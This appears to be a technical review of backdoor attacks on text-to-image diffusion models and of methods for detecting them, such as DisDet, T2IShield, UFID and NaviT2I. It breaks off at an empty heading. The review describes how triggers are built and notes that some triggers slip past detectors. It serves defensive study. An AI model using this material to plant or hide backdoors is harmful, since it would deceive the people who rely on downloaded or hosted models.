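# Distribution-based detection of backdoors in black-box diffusion models, and its limits

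## What is a backdoor in a diffusion model, and what can a defender see of it?

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. One example is Stable Diffusion, an openly released model that turns written descriptions into images. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in such a model. The model generates ordinary images unless its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it generates what the attacker chose, called the target. Backdoors are a danger because most users rely on models whose training they did not observe. They can't afford to train a model from scratch, so they download a finished one from a site such as Hugging Face, adapt one that a stranger has released, or send requests to a company that runs one on its own machines.

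### From noise to image

Training starts with real images and spoils them. Write x₀ for an image, which is an array of pixel values. Over T steps the training procedure repeatedly shrinks the array a little and adds a little Gaussian noise; Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, give 1,000 as a typical T. Because sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, one formula jumps straight from the clean image to any step t:

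xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is an array of standard Gaussian noise, and ᾱₜ is the product of the factors α₁, α₂, …, αₜ. Each factor is slightly below 1 and sets how much of the image is kept at that step. When ᾱₜ is 0.25, the array is 0.5 times the original image plus 0.87 times the noise. By the last step, ᾱₜ is close to zero, so the image is effectively gone and the array follows the distribution N(0, I), in which the values are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1.

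A neural network then learns to undo the damage. It receives a noisy array xₜ and the step number t, and it outputs a prediction ε̂(xₜ, t) of the noise in the array. Training minimises the squared difference between ε and ε̂ over many images and steps. To generate a new image, the user (or the software on the user's behalf) draws an array from N(0, I), the initial noise, and works backwards from step T to step 0:

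xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · [xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · ε̂(xₜ, t)] + σₜ · z

The bracket removes part of the predicted noise, and the last term adds a small amount of fresh noise z. Running a thousand such steps is slow. A procedure called DDIM is faster because it skips steps, though it loses some quality. In its usual form it adds no fresh noise, so the initial noise alone determines the image.

Text-to-image models have a second input, the prompt. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion into three modules. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of numerical vectors, called the embedding. An image autoencoder converts full pictures to a compressed representation and back, and the model denoises the compressed form because that takes less computation. The denoising network, a U-Net, predicts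 the noise from the noisy array, the step number and the embedding.

The embedding enters the U-Net through layers known as cross-attention. For each region of the half-finished image, such a layer computes how relevant each word of the prompt is and mixes in information from the words accordingly. At every step the model also makes a noise prediction with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two:

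noise removed = ε̂(empty) + s · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(empty)], with s ≥ 1

A larger s ties the picture more closely to the text. The model's output depends on its weights and two inputs, the noise and the prompt, and an attacker can put a trigger in either one.

### Two requirements, two places for a trigger

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, set two requirements for a successful backdoor. Utility means that the model performs about as well as an untampered one when the trigger is absent, and specificity means that it reliably produces the target when the trigger is present. In their scenario, the user tests the downloaded model with the Fréchet inception distance, a score that compares statistics of its images with those of the training images. The model passes because the user generates images from clean noise, which is very unlikely to contain the trigger by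 accident. Ordinary quality control therefore cannot detect a backdoor that meets the utility requirement, so a defender has to look for something other than bad images.

A trigger in the noise can be an image blended into the whole array or a small patch stuck onto part of it. For the blended kind, Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, define the triggered input as

triggered input = (1 − γ) · trigger + γ · Gaussian noise

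with γ between 0 and 1 and the trigger's pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The triggered array then follows N((1 − γ)·trigger, γ²I) and no longer N(0, I). Take γ = 0.6 and a white trigger pixel of value 1: at that position the noise has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.6, where clean noise has 0 and 1. Not every attack follows this formula. Chou and colleagues add the trigger to noise of full strength, which moves the mean and leaves the variance at 1. A test that relies on shrunken variance would catch the blended trigger and miss theirs.

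One set of weights can produce both behaviours because the attacker trains the model to start from two regions. The learned steps turn arrays that look like draws from N(0, I) into ordinary images, and arrays from the shifted region into the target.

When the trigger is in the prompt, the initial noise stays clean. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, used single characters as triggers, including the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks identical to the Latin one on screen but has a different character code. They also used emojis, names and whole words. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used innocuous phrases. In one of their examples, "beautiful car" makes the model generate a Chow Chow dog. In the more recent *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against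 Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), the meaning of the prompt activates the backdoor instead of fixed wording, so no single character or word reveals it.

### What the attacker gets

An image classifier can only give a wrong label, but a generator can go wrong in as many ways as there are pictures. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, sort the attacks they implement by four effects:

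- a fixed image, the same picture whenever the trigger appears;
- a swapped object, such as a cat where the prompt asked for a dog;
- an inserted patch, a set pattern pasted into an otherwise normal picture;
- an added style, such as black and white.

They propose a fifth themselves, an extra object beside the requested ones. The categories are not clear-cut. Lin and colleagues file TrojDiff under fixed images, but Chen and colleagues built it for three kinds of target, only one of which is a single image. The other two are classes of images, one from inside the training data and one from outside it, and a model that has learned such a target produces a different image each time. This variation matters for any defence that relies on triggered outputs looking alike.

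Seven attacks, or families of attack, recur in the tests of defences. They differ in which part of the system they alter.

- BadDiffusion, the attack of Chou and colleagues described above, changes the noising process that the model learns to reverse; the sampling procedure stays as it was.
- TrojDiff also changes the learned process, and its attacker uses a modified sampling procedure for triggered noise.
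- VillanDiffusion, from Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, extends BadDiffusion to other model types, to many standard samplers and to triggers in the caption, and leaves the text encoder untouched.
- Rickrolling changes only the text encoder, which then translates a triggered prompt into the embedding of a different prompt or adds a hidden attribute to it.
- BadT2I, from Zhai and colleagues, changes the U-Net and covers patches, objects and styles.
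- EvilEdit, as Lin and colleagues describe it, rewrites weights in the cross-attention layers directly, without training data.
- Personalisation attacks misuse methods that teach a model a new concept from a handful of pictures. Huang and colleagues studied two: the version based on Textual Inversion changes the text encoder's side, and the version based on DreamBooth changes the U-Net.

Rickrolling alters only the text encoder and BadT2I alters only the U-Net, so a defence that inspects just one of these components will miss one of the attacks.

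Huang and colleagues also list LoRA among the personalisation methods. A LoRA adapter is a small add-on that changes a model's weight matrices by a low-rank update. The adapted model replaces each such matrix W with W + B·A, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, the adapter stores 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The adapter file can be distributed separately from the base model, so a user with a trustworthy base model can still introduce a backdoor by loading an adapter.

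These attacks vary widely in how strongly they disturb the image. Lin and colleagues ran five of them on Stable Diffusion 1.5, each meant to replace a dog with a cat, and had the language model GPT-4o answer questions about each image. Rickrolling produced the cat in 96.8% of triggered images but kept only 5.5% of the prompt's other content. EvilEdit produced the cat in 61.1% and kept 85.3% of the other content, while BadT2I produced it in 40.3% and kept 82.2%. The Textual Inversion attack succeeded in 88.7% of triggered images and the DreamBooth attack in 51.3%. This difference fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that the trigger phrase in the DreamBooth version has to stand for both the ordinary object and the target, so the model sometimes produces one and sometimes the other.

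The percentages depend on the judge: EvilEdit scored 37.1% with an image classifier, well below its score with GPT-4o. Under both judges, though, Rickrolling produced the cat far more often than EvilEdit did. The trade-off between producing the target and preserving the rest of the picture is awkward for defenders. An attack that replaces the whole scene is conspicuous, but one that swaps an object, works a little over half the time and leaves the umbrella and the beach in place provides much less evidence for a test on finished images.

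### Three levels of access

The signs of a backdoor that a defender can look for depend on their access to the model. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box, gray-box and white-box access for attackers, and the same division applies to defenders with little change. "Step-level" is a more informative name for gray-box access, because the defender also sees the model's outputs at each denoising step.

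| Access | What the defender sees | What remains hidden | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Finished images for the inputs the defender submits | Noise predictions, weights, activations | A customer of a hosted service |
| Step-level | Finished images and the noise prediction at every step | Weights, activations | An auditor to whom the host exposes the denoising loop |
| White-box | Everything above, the weights and all internal activations | The trigger and the target, if there are any | Anyone who downloads the model |

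Defences exist at every level of access. In *BlackMirror* (2026), the defender works from finished images and asks a separate vision-language model which objects are in the picture, whether any region looks pasted in, and what style it has. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes its method, which compares noise predictions at neighbouring steps, as gray-box. Most early defences needed white-box access, and some recent ones still do. In *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026), the defender reads parameters and intermediate responses, and *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also assumes white-box access.

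In both of those white-box papers, the defender has only the model's weights and a small set of clean examples, and knows nothing in advance about the backdoor. Defenders usually use such examples to set the threshold, the score above which a test reports a backdoor.

Papers use the label "black-box" to mean different things, so it needs more care than the other two. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as access to input queries and generated results only, which sounds like the access any customer has. But its method adds Gaussian noise to the input and checks whether the output stays the same. For a model without prompts, the input is the initial noise, so the defender must be able to submit a noise array it has chosen. Commercial image services usually don't accept such an array. They mostly take a prompt and some settings, perhaps including a seed number from which their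 own software draws the noise. A company that filters incoming requests to a model it hosts could run the noise version of the test, but most of its customers could not. With text-to-image models, a defender who is only a customer can vary the prompt instead.

### Judging an input or judging a model

Defenders have two different tasks. One is input-level detection, which means checking whether a particular prompt or noise array carries a trigger. Defenders do this while the model is in use, and any trigger is in the input they are examining. The white-box method in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* is also designed to locate the trigger words.

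Model-level detection means determining whether a model contains a backdoor before anyone has seen a trigger. This is the harder problem, because the backdoor is designed not to show in ordinary use. One common approach is trigger recovery (called trigger inversion in the papers), a search for an input pattern that makes the suspect model behave as if triggered. A recovered pattern can also help the defender check single inputs. In *TERD* (2024), the defender takes the recovered pattern as the mean of a second noise distribution and rejects any noise array that fits this distribution better than it fits N(0, I).

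Papers differ in how they use "input-level" and "model-level". Lin and colleagues call a defence input-level if it examines inputs or candidate models to prevent the target from appearing, and model-level only if it removes the backdoor from the weights. They would therefore classify a test that rejects a suspect model without repairing it as input-level, whereas this report calls it model-level detection.

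### Measuring a detector

A detector usually assigns each input a score and flags the inputs that score above a threshold. Suppose ten prompts arrive, four triggered and six clean. The triggered ones score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the clean ones 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.45, the detector flags five prompts, three triggered and two clean.

- Recall is the share of triggered inputs that the detector flags: 3 of 4, or 75%.
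- The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags: 2 of 6, or 33%.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are triggered: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67.
- AUC, the area under the curve of recall plotted against false positive rate, summarises all possible thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Of the 24 possible pairs, the triggered prompt wins 22, so the AUC is 0.92.

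An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance. A detector with a high AUC can still make bad decisions if its threshold is poorly chosen. Raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.65 would have kept the same detector's recall at 75% and eliminated its false positives, but a defender who has seen only clean prompts cannot know that 0.65 is the better choice.

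Precision and F1 also depend on how common triggers are. If 600 clean prompts arrive with the four triggered ones, and the detector keeps its first threshold and its false positive rate of one in three, it flags 200 clean prompts along with the same three triggered ones. Precision falls from 60% to about 1.5%, while recall, false positive rate and AUC do not change. For model-level detection, the definitions are the same with models in place of prompts, but backdoored models are laborious to produce, and in a test on ten of them a single miss lowers recall by ten percentage points.

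## Why look at distributions rather than at parts of the architecture?

Researchers first studied backdoors in classifiers, networks that sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories. The literature on defending classifiers is large. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) covers 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Defenders of image generators could not simply reuse these methods, because traditional defences exploit the trigger's control over the predicted label and a generator has no labels (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*).

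A typical backdoor test for a classifier changes the input around a possible trigger and checks whether the label stays the same. If a network reports a speed limit for a stop sign with a sticker on it, and still does so after the defender blends other photographs into the picture, the sticker probably determines the label. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* calls the assumption behind such tests "trigger dominance". This assumption often fails for generators because their backdoor targets vary. For example, when a trigger swaps a cat for a zebra, the other words in the prompt still determine the background, so the picture changes when those words change.

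The target is also unknown. With a ten-category classifier, a defender can search for a trigger that leads to each category in turn, but a generator has no such list of possible targets. Repeated testing also takes a lot of computation, because each altered prompt requires generating another image. Defenders with access to the weights therefore looked for a trigger's effects inside the network.

### Reading the attention maps

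The cross-attention layers, which link words to regions of the image, were an obvious place to start looking for backdoors. They produce one map for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt. In a clean model, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog appears. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, noticed that a trigger makes the maps of all the tokens look alike. They suggest this happens because the trigger has to suppress the other words to impose its target.

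The simpler of T2IShield's two tests runs the full 50 denoising steps, averages each token's map over them, and measures how far the maps lie from their common mean:

F = (1/L) · Σᵢ ‖M⁽ⁱ⁾ − M̄‖

L is the number of tokens, M⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map of token i, M̄ is the mean map, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. For two tokens and an image with only two regions, F is 0.57 if the maps are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), and 0.07 if they are (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55). The test flags a prompt when F falls below a threshold.

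A single number loses detail, so the other test computes a covariance matrix, which records how the maps vary together, and passes it to a linear classifier. Wang and colleagues trained that classifier on 3,000 clean prompts and 3,000 prompts with triggers from the Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion attacks. T2IShield reached an F1 of 0.89 against the same two attacks, which is weak evidence that it would detect other kinds.

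A later paper from the same group, *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examines how the maps change rather than the maps themselves. It focuses on the end-of-prompt token, a marker that the text encoder adds and that summarises the whole prompt. In the early steps, this token's map changes faster than the other tokens' maps do on average if the prompt is clean, and more slowly if it contains a trigger. The score is this token's rate of change minus the average rate for the others, summed over a few steps, and a low score counts as evidence of a trigger. A more elaborate version treats the maps as a network of points that influence one another, and solves a differential equation for how they change together before making the same comparison.

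The elaborate version had an average AUC of 0.88 with the end-of-prompt token but only 0.64 with the beginning-of-prompt token. The thresholds came from triggered prompts, though from different backdoored models than those in the final test. A defender facing an unfamiliar attack has no such prompts.

### Testing one word at a time

Xu and colleagues found that the attention maps look almost normal under EvilEdit and the personalisation attacks, which alter one kind of object and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. Their method, GrainPS, examines an earlier step, in which each cross-attention layer multiplies the text embedding by two matrices to produce "keys" and "values", the form in which the U-Net uses the text. In a clean model, "beautiful cat" and "cat" have very similar keys and values, but these differ more if "beautiful cat" is a trigger phrase.

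GrainPS works as follows:

1. A language tool picks out the object words in the prompt, and the method pairs every word with every object word.
2. For each pair, it computes the keys and values of the pair and of the object word alone, and averages their similarity over all cross-attention layers.
3. It subtracts the similarity that BERT, a separate language model, gives for the same two phrases.
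4. It marks a pair as suspicious if the result is below −0.29, counts the mark double if the two words are neighbours, and flags the prompt when one word's count exceeds 2.

Subtracting the BERT similarity from the image model's similarity prevents false alarms over words that legitimately change an object. Suppose the similarity between "motorcycle store" and "store" is 0.55 in the image model and 0.70 in BERT. The score is −0.15, which is unremarkable. A trigger phrase with the same image-model similarity but 0.90 in BERT would score −0.35. Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only clean prompts, by averaging the lowest 5% of scores from 1,000 of them.

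NaviT2I, the method of Zhai and colleagues, examines much more of the network. It blanks out one token at a time, skipping common words such as "the", and measures how much the activations change throughout the U-Net. It divides that change by the distance between the embeddings of the original and altered prompts, so a word that strongly affects both the meaning and the activations does not necessarily get a high value. The prompt's score is the largest of these values divided by the mean of those below the 75th percentile. For the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 5.0, that mean is 1.0 and the score is 5.

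All this happens in the first denoising step. Zhai and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained model and under mild conditions, the difference between the noise predictions for two prompts shrinks exponentially as the noise level falls. When they switched prompts partway through generation, whether the target appeared depended on the earlier prompt, even when the later one was used for more steps.

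The threshold is the mean score of clean prompts plus 1.2 standard deviations. If clean scores were Gaussian, about 11.5% of clean prompts would exceed it, which is a lot of false alarms for a filter on a busy service.

### Disturbing the attention

Attackers have since reduced the traces that these checks rely on. One attack, IBA, uses sentence structure as its trigger. "The child at table drew on big paper" activates the backdoor, but "The child drew on big paper at table" does not. Both sentences contain the same words, so no single word is the trigger. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* therefore describes a more active test, SET, which disturbs the cross-attention layers and records their response.

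An attention layer gives each token a raw score and then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. SET multiplies the raw scores by a factor before the conversion. Two tokens with scores 2 and 1 normally receive weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A factor of 0.2 brings the weights closer together, to 0.55 and 0.45, while a factor of 7 gives the first token almost all the weight. SET applies five factors, from 0.2 to 20, during the first five denoising steps. For each combination of factor, step and layer, it computes the mean squared difference between the disturbed output and the normal one, and collects these differences in a vector.

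The defender then trains a small network on clean prompts to map such vectors to points that cluster around a centre c. SET flags a prompt x, whose point is z(x), if

‖z(x) − c‖² > R²

where R is a radius learned from the same prompts. Distance from the clean cluster is the right criterion because the direction of the effect is not fixed. A theorem in the paper shows that triggered prompts may respond more strongly than clean ones or less strongly, depending on the attack.

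The five checks depend on the network's design to different degrees:

| Check | What it reads | What a defender would have to rebuild for another design |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | Cross-attention maps of the U-Net, averaged over all steps | A source of one map per token; the threshold and the trained classifier |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | Step-to-step change in those maps | The same maps, a token that summarises the prompt, the choice of steps and the threshold |
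| GrainPS | Keys and values computed from the text | The point at which text enters the network; the threshold |
| NaviT2I | Activations of attention, convolutional and other linear layers | The list of layers, the averaging rule for each type and the threshold |
| SET | Responses of U-Net cross-attention layers at a resolution of 16 × 16 | The choice of layers and scaling factors; the trained network and its radius |

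### Does the case for distributions hold?

Three premises support the preference for distributions. Users of a hosted service cannot read the model's internals. Signals that researchers pick by hand are tied to one network. A backdoor has to change some distribution in order to act, so there is a change to detect in any architecture.

The first premise is true, and such customers can't run any of the five checks. But most of the papers behind these checks are about a different victim, someone who downloads an untrusted model and therefore has all its weights. A company that hosts a model also has the weights, and can screen its customers' prompts with any check. Neither of these defenders has to rely on finished images alone for lack of access.

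Hand-picked signals are only partly tied to one network. Dynamic Attention Analysis set its thresholds on Stable Diffusion 1.4, then moved a backdoored text encoder into two related models with the same basic design. The more elaborate version of the method still had F1 and AUC above 0.9. Zhai and colleagues tested detectors on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has a transformer in place of the U-Net. T2IShield could not run on it, NaviT2I still detected triggers, and UFID, which needs no access to the model's internals, did little better than chance.

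These checks can fail even without a change of architecture. Xu and colleagues tested T2IShield on the kind of U-Net it was built for, and its recall was 95% against Rickrolling but 33% against EvilEdit and 15% against a personalisation attack. UFID's recall against the same attacks was 83%, 3% and 7%. T2IShield uses attention maps and UFID compares finished images, but both rely on the trigger dominating the picture, and both fail when it replaces only one object. Testing outputs instead of internals therefore does not correct a wrong assumption about what triggers do.

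The premise that a backdoor must change some distribution is the strongest of the three, and is close to true by definition. If a model produced the same distribution of images as a clean model for every input, it would have no backdoor in any useful sense. But a defender may still be unable to detect the change. It may not occur in the distribution the defender tests; for example, a trigger in the prompt doesn't alter the initial noise. The change also appears only with triggered inputs, which a defender screening a whole model doesn't have. And it is a change relative to a clean version of the model, which the defender usually doesn't have either.

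Nor does the premise favour outputs over internals. The network computes the image from its internal states, so a change in the images requires a change in those states. Information theory makes this precise with the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. By a standard result, the data-processing inequality, computing one quantity from another can never increase the divergence:

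KL(images with trigger ‖ images without) ≤ KL(internal states with trigger ‖ internal states without)

In principle, a defender who can inspect a model's internals has at least as much evidence as one who sees only the images it generates. The argument for testing outputs therefore has to rest on access and convenience. Access to internals doesn't help a defender who inspects the wrong layer, though, which is roughly what happened to T2IShield with EvilEdit.

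Distributional and architecture-specific methods also overlap. NaviT2I fits a Gaussian to the scores of clean prompts, and SET learns the region that clean prompts occupy. Both therefore test distributions, using measurements from inside the model.

### Accuracy and cost

Three groups compared several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The average AUCs from their comparisons are below, using the covariance test for T2IShield and the more elaborate version of Dynamic Attention Analysis.

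| Method | Access | Tests by Wang and colleagues (5 attacks) | Tests by Zhai and colleagues (8 attack variants) | Tests in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (5 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | White-box | 0.783 | 0.780 | 0.693 |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | White-box | 0.877 | not tested | 0.860 |
| NaviT2I | White-box | not tested | 0.963 | 0.850 |
| SET | White-box | not tested | not tested | 0.951 |
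| UFID | Black-box | 0.773 | 0.693 | 0.457 |

Each group's method ranks first in its own tests, and NaviT2I dropped by 11 points when someone else ran it. Such differences are common in this field. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments on classifiers and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the experimental setup. The ranking of the white-box methods is therefore uncertain, but UFID came last in all three comparisons. UFID dates from 2024, so these figures do not show how newer black-box tests such as BlackMirror compare.

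The averages also don't show how well UFID does against VillanDiffusion, an attack that replaces the whole picture. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* reports an AUC of 0.999 for UFID against this attack, slightly above SET's. Xu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.98 for UFID and 0.93 for their own GrainPS. When the trigger dominates the image, the finished pictures are enough to detect it.

White-box checks can also be much faster. Dynamic Attention Analysis needs five or six denoising steps and took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt on one graphics card, whereas UFID generated 15 images and took 47 seconds. On a different card, NaviT2I took 1.2 seconds and UFID, with only four images, took 33. Not all white-box checks are this fast, however. In tests by Xu and colleagues, GrainPS took 11.8 seconds and UFID took 18.7. A check that stops after a few steps can also block a prompt before the model has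 produced the backdoor's target.

A defender who has the weights thus has good reason to use them, and researchers were still designing white-box checks, such as SET, in 2026. The stealthiest attacks remain hard to detect even with the weights. Against IBA, SET had an AUC of 0.93 but classified only 65% of prompts correctly, on a test where guessing would get half right.

### The choices inside a distributional test

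A defender who tests outputs still has to make some choices by hand. To compare two images, UFID needs an encoder that turns each into a vector. The tests by Wang and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, so whether two images counted as similar depended on what CLIP had learned to represent. A small patch in one corner may barely change the vector, although a person would notice it at once.

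The defender must also choose how to vary the prompt and how many images to generate. Against Rickrolling, UFID's AUC was 0.98 in the tests with 15 images per prompt and 0.73 in those with four. The two sets of tests also differed in other ways, so the number of images may explain only part of the gap. T2IShield has a step that uses only finished images and depends on a similar choice. To find the trigger in a flagged prompt, it cuts the prompt in half, generates an image from each half as needed, and keeps a half whose image resembles the original. This works if the target appears even without the discarded words. Xu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.79 for this search with Rickrolling and zero with EvilEdit.

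Thresholds cause problems at every level of access. In tests by Wang and colleagues, T2IShield's simpler test had an AUC of 0.94 against IBA, so it ranked triggered and clean prompts in nearly the right order. But its F1 at the preset threshold was 0.007, because almost all of IBA's scores fell on the clean side. UFID's threshold came from 3,000 clean prompts and involved no assumption about the network's design. UFID had an AUC of 0.66 against IBA and flagged none of the triggered prompts.

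## Can a trigger be seen in the input noise?

In theory, the initial noise is the best case for a distributional test. Clean noise follows N(0, I) by design, so anyone can generate a million clean arrays on a laptop and see how they score, whereas defenders who test prompts or images have to estimate normal behaviour from a limited set of clean examples. The test also runs without the model, so the network's architecture doesn't matter.

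### How DisDet scores an array

Sui, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *DisDet*, describe a test that looks at the values in a single noise array. It has four steps:

1. Sort the values into 50 bins by size and compute the share of values in each bin.
2. Do the same for clean Gaussian noise.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the two histograms. If pᵢ is the suspect array's share in bin i and qᵢ the clean share, the score is Σᵢ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).
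4. Flag the array if its score reaches the threshold, which is the mean score of clean arrays plus three standard deviations.

Suppose the score used only three bins: below −1, between −1 and 1, and above 1. Clean noise has about 16%, 68% and 16% of its values in these bins. An array with 5%, 85% and 10% would score 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.16) + 0.85 · ln(0.85/0.68) + 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.16), which is about 0.085.

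Clean arrays don't score exactly zero, because a limited number of random draws never fills the bins in the exact proportions. These chance deviations shrink as the array grows. Sui and colleagues tested models trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour pictures of animals and vehicles) and CelebA (celebrity portraits). A CIFAR-10 array has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values, and a CelebA array has four times as many, 3 × 64 × 64 = 12,288. The average clean score should therefore be about a quarter as large for CelebA, and the measured averages were 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.007 for CelebA.

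| Input | Score on CIFAR-10 | Score on CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Clean noise | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 0.007 ± 0.003 |
| Threshold | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| TrojDiff trigger (a Hello Kitty picture) | 0.183 ± 0.012 | 0.165 ± 0.006 |
| BadDiffusion trigger (a pair of glasses) | 0.269 ± 0.015 | 0.260 ± 0.007 |

The CIFAR-10 threshold is 0.031 + 3 × 0.012 = 0.067, and TrojDiff's average score exceeds it by almost ten standard deviations of the clean scores. The test flagged every array with either trigger and passed at least 99.8% of the clean ones. It took 0.0014 seconds per array.

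The margin of three standard deviations is a matter of convenience. With a margin of one, only 84% of clean arrays would pass, so a user who redraws the noise after each rejection would need about 20% more attempts. That is a minor inconvenience compared with a false alarm about a prompt, which a user can't simply redraw.

### Why blending changes the score

TrojDiff's formula for triggered noise makes it possible to calculate roughly what the score should be. Take a trigger that has the same value at every position. The values of the triggered array then follow N(m, γ²), where m is the shift that the trigger causes and γ is the factor by which blending shrinks the noise. The KL divergence from N(0, 1) is the average of ln p(x) − ln q(x) over triggered values x, where p is the triggered density and q the clean one. Written out, the difference is

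ln p(x) − ln q(x) = −ln γ − (x − m)²/(2γ²) + x²/2

On average, (x − m)² equals γ² and x² equals γ² + m². Substituting these gives

KL = ½ · (γ² + m² − 1 − ln γ²)

For γ = 0.6 and m = 0.1, this is ½ · (0.36 + 0.01 − 1 + 1.022), or about 0.196. Nearly all of it comes from the smaller spread, since setting m = 0 still gives 0.191.

The calculation is only an illustration, because a Hello Kitty picture has light and dark areas, each with its own m, and the histogram mixes them. The calculated 0.196 is therefore so close to the measured 0.183 partly by luck. But the formula explains why the score stays high when the trigger barely changes the average brightness of the noise.

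The score is weak when the attacker adds the trigger to noise of full strength, because γ is then 1 and the formula reduces to m²/2. A uniform shift of 0.1 then contributes only 0.005, less than half the standard deviation of clean CIFAR-10 scores. BadDiffusion originally used noise of full strength, but Sui and colleagues define triggered noise with the factor γ in general, and they reran BadDiffusion themselves with the glasses picture. If they blended that picture too, the score of 0.269 may not apply to the original attack.

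### What a histogram leaves out

A histogram contains no information about position. Sorting the values of a clean array from smallest to largest produces a gradient from dark to light, which is obviously not random noise, but the array's DisDet score does not change.

Small triggers are also a problem, because the histogram pools them with the clean noise around them. If a patch covers a tenth of the array, the whole array's divergence is at most a tenth of the patch's. Sui and colleagues (2024) left patches out of the first version of their paper, arguing that patching is a special case of blending and easier to see. In the published version, they tested TrojDiff's patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and caught it 90.4% of the time. That is a good detection rate, though it leaves about a tenth of triggered arrays undetected.

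Most seriously, Sui and colleagues report a trigger of their own that scores 0.025 on CIFAR-10, below the average for clean noise, and passes the test 99.9% of the time. They conclude that future defences should use a different framework. The perfect detection rates for the Hello Kitty and glasses triggers were therefore achieved against attackers who had not tried to avoid the test. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly warns that a related check, which computes the KL divergence between a recovered trigger and Gaussian noise, can fail if the trigger closely resembles Gaussian noise.

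DisDet also provides no information about the model. Truong and colleagues point out that it can check a supplied noise array but cannot recover a trigger. It would flag a Hello Kitty array even if the model were clean, and it would miss a backdoored model as long as nobody used the trigger.

### Who has noise to test?

If the trigger is in the prompt, the noise is clean and no test of the noise can do better than chance. Sui and colleagues tested only models that take no prompt and left models such as Stable Diffusion to future work. *TERD* also concentrates on triggers in the noise, arguing that defenders can easily deal with prompt triggers by cleaning up the text encoder or having people inspect the inputs. This now looks too optimistic, because EvilEdit doesn't touch the text encoder, and IBA's trigger is an ordinary sentence with an unusual word order, which a human reader would probably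 let through.

Testing the statistics of prompts instead of noise is unlikely to help. According to *Backdoor Sentinel*, a trigger typically changes the distribution of prompts very little but greatly changes the distribution of generated images.

The other difficulty is that customers of most commercial image services never handle the noise. Sui and colleagues concede that assuming someone can tamper with the initial noise, as noise triggers require, "might currently seem impractical", and they suggest two situations in which the assumption could hold. In one, compromised hardware adds the trigger to all the noise it produces. In the other, a company lets users submit their own noise, for instance so that they can save an array that gave them a picture they liked, and a malicious user submits noise containing the trigger.

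DisDet suits the second situation well, because the company receives the array, can check it in about a millisecond and can refuse it. With compromised hardware, the test helps only if it runs on another machine, and the owner might not need it, because a model that receives the trigger every time would produce the target every time. In both cases, the defender could more simply ignore the supplied noise and draw a new array from a trusted source, so a test is useful only to a defender who has a reason to accept noise from someone else.

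Such a defender could also try to remove the trigger. Sui and colleagues smoothed the noise with a Gaussian filter, and TrojDiff's success rate fell from 100% to 5%. But the Fréchet inception distance of ordinary images, for which lower is better, rose from 4.59 to 30.86, whereas with DisDet it was 4.63. Smoothing makes neighbouring values similar, so the clean noise is no longer the kind of input the model learned to handle.

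Legitimate users may also submit noise that isn't perfectly Gaussian. Some adjust the initial noise until the picture scores well for beauty or match with the prompt. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, note that noise from an earlier method of this kind often drifts away from N(0, I). Some watermarks also change the noise on purpose. A departure from Gaussian noise is therefore not in itself evidence of a backdoor, and a company that accepts custom noise arrays would have to decide whether to reject these legitimate inputs too.

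### Richer tests of one array

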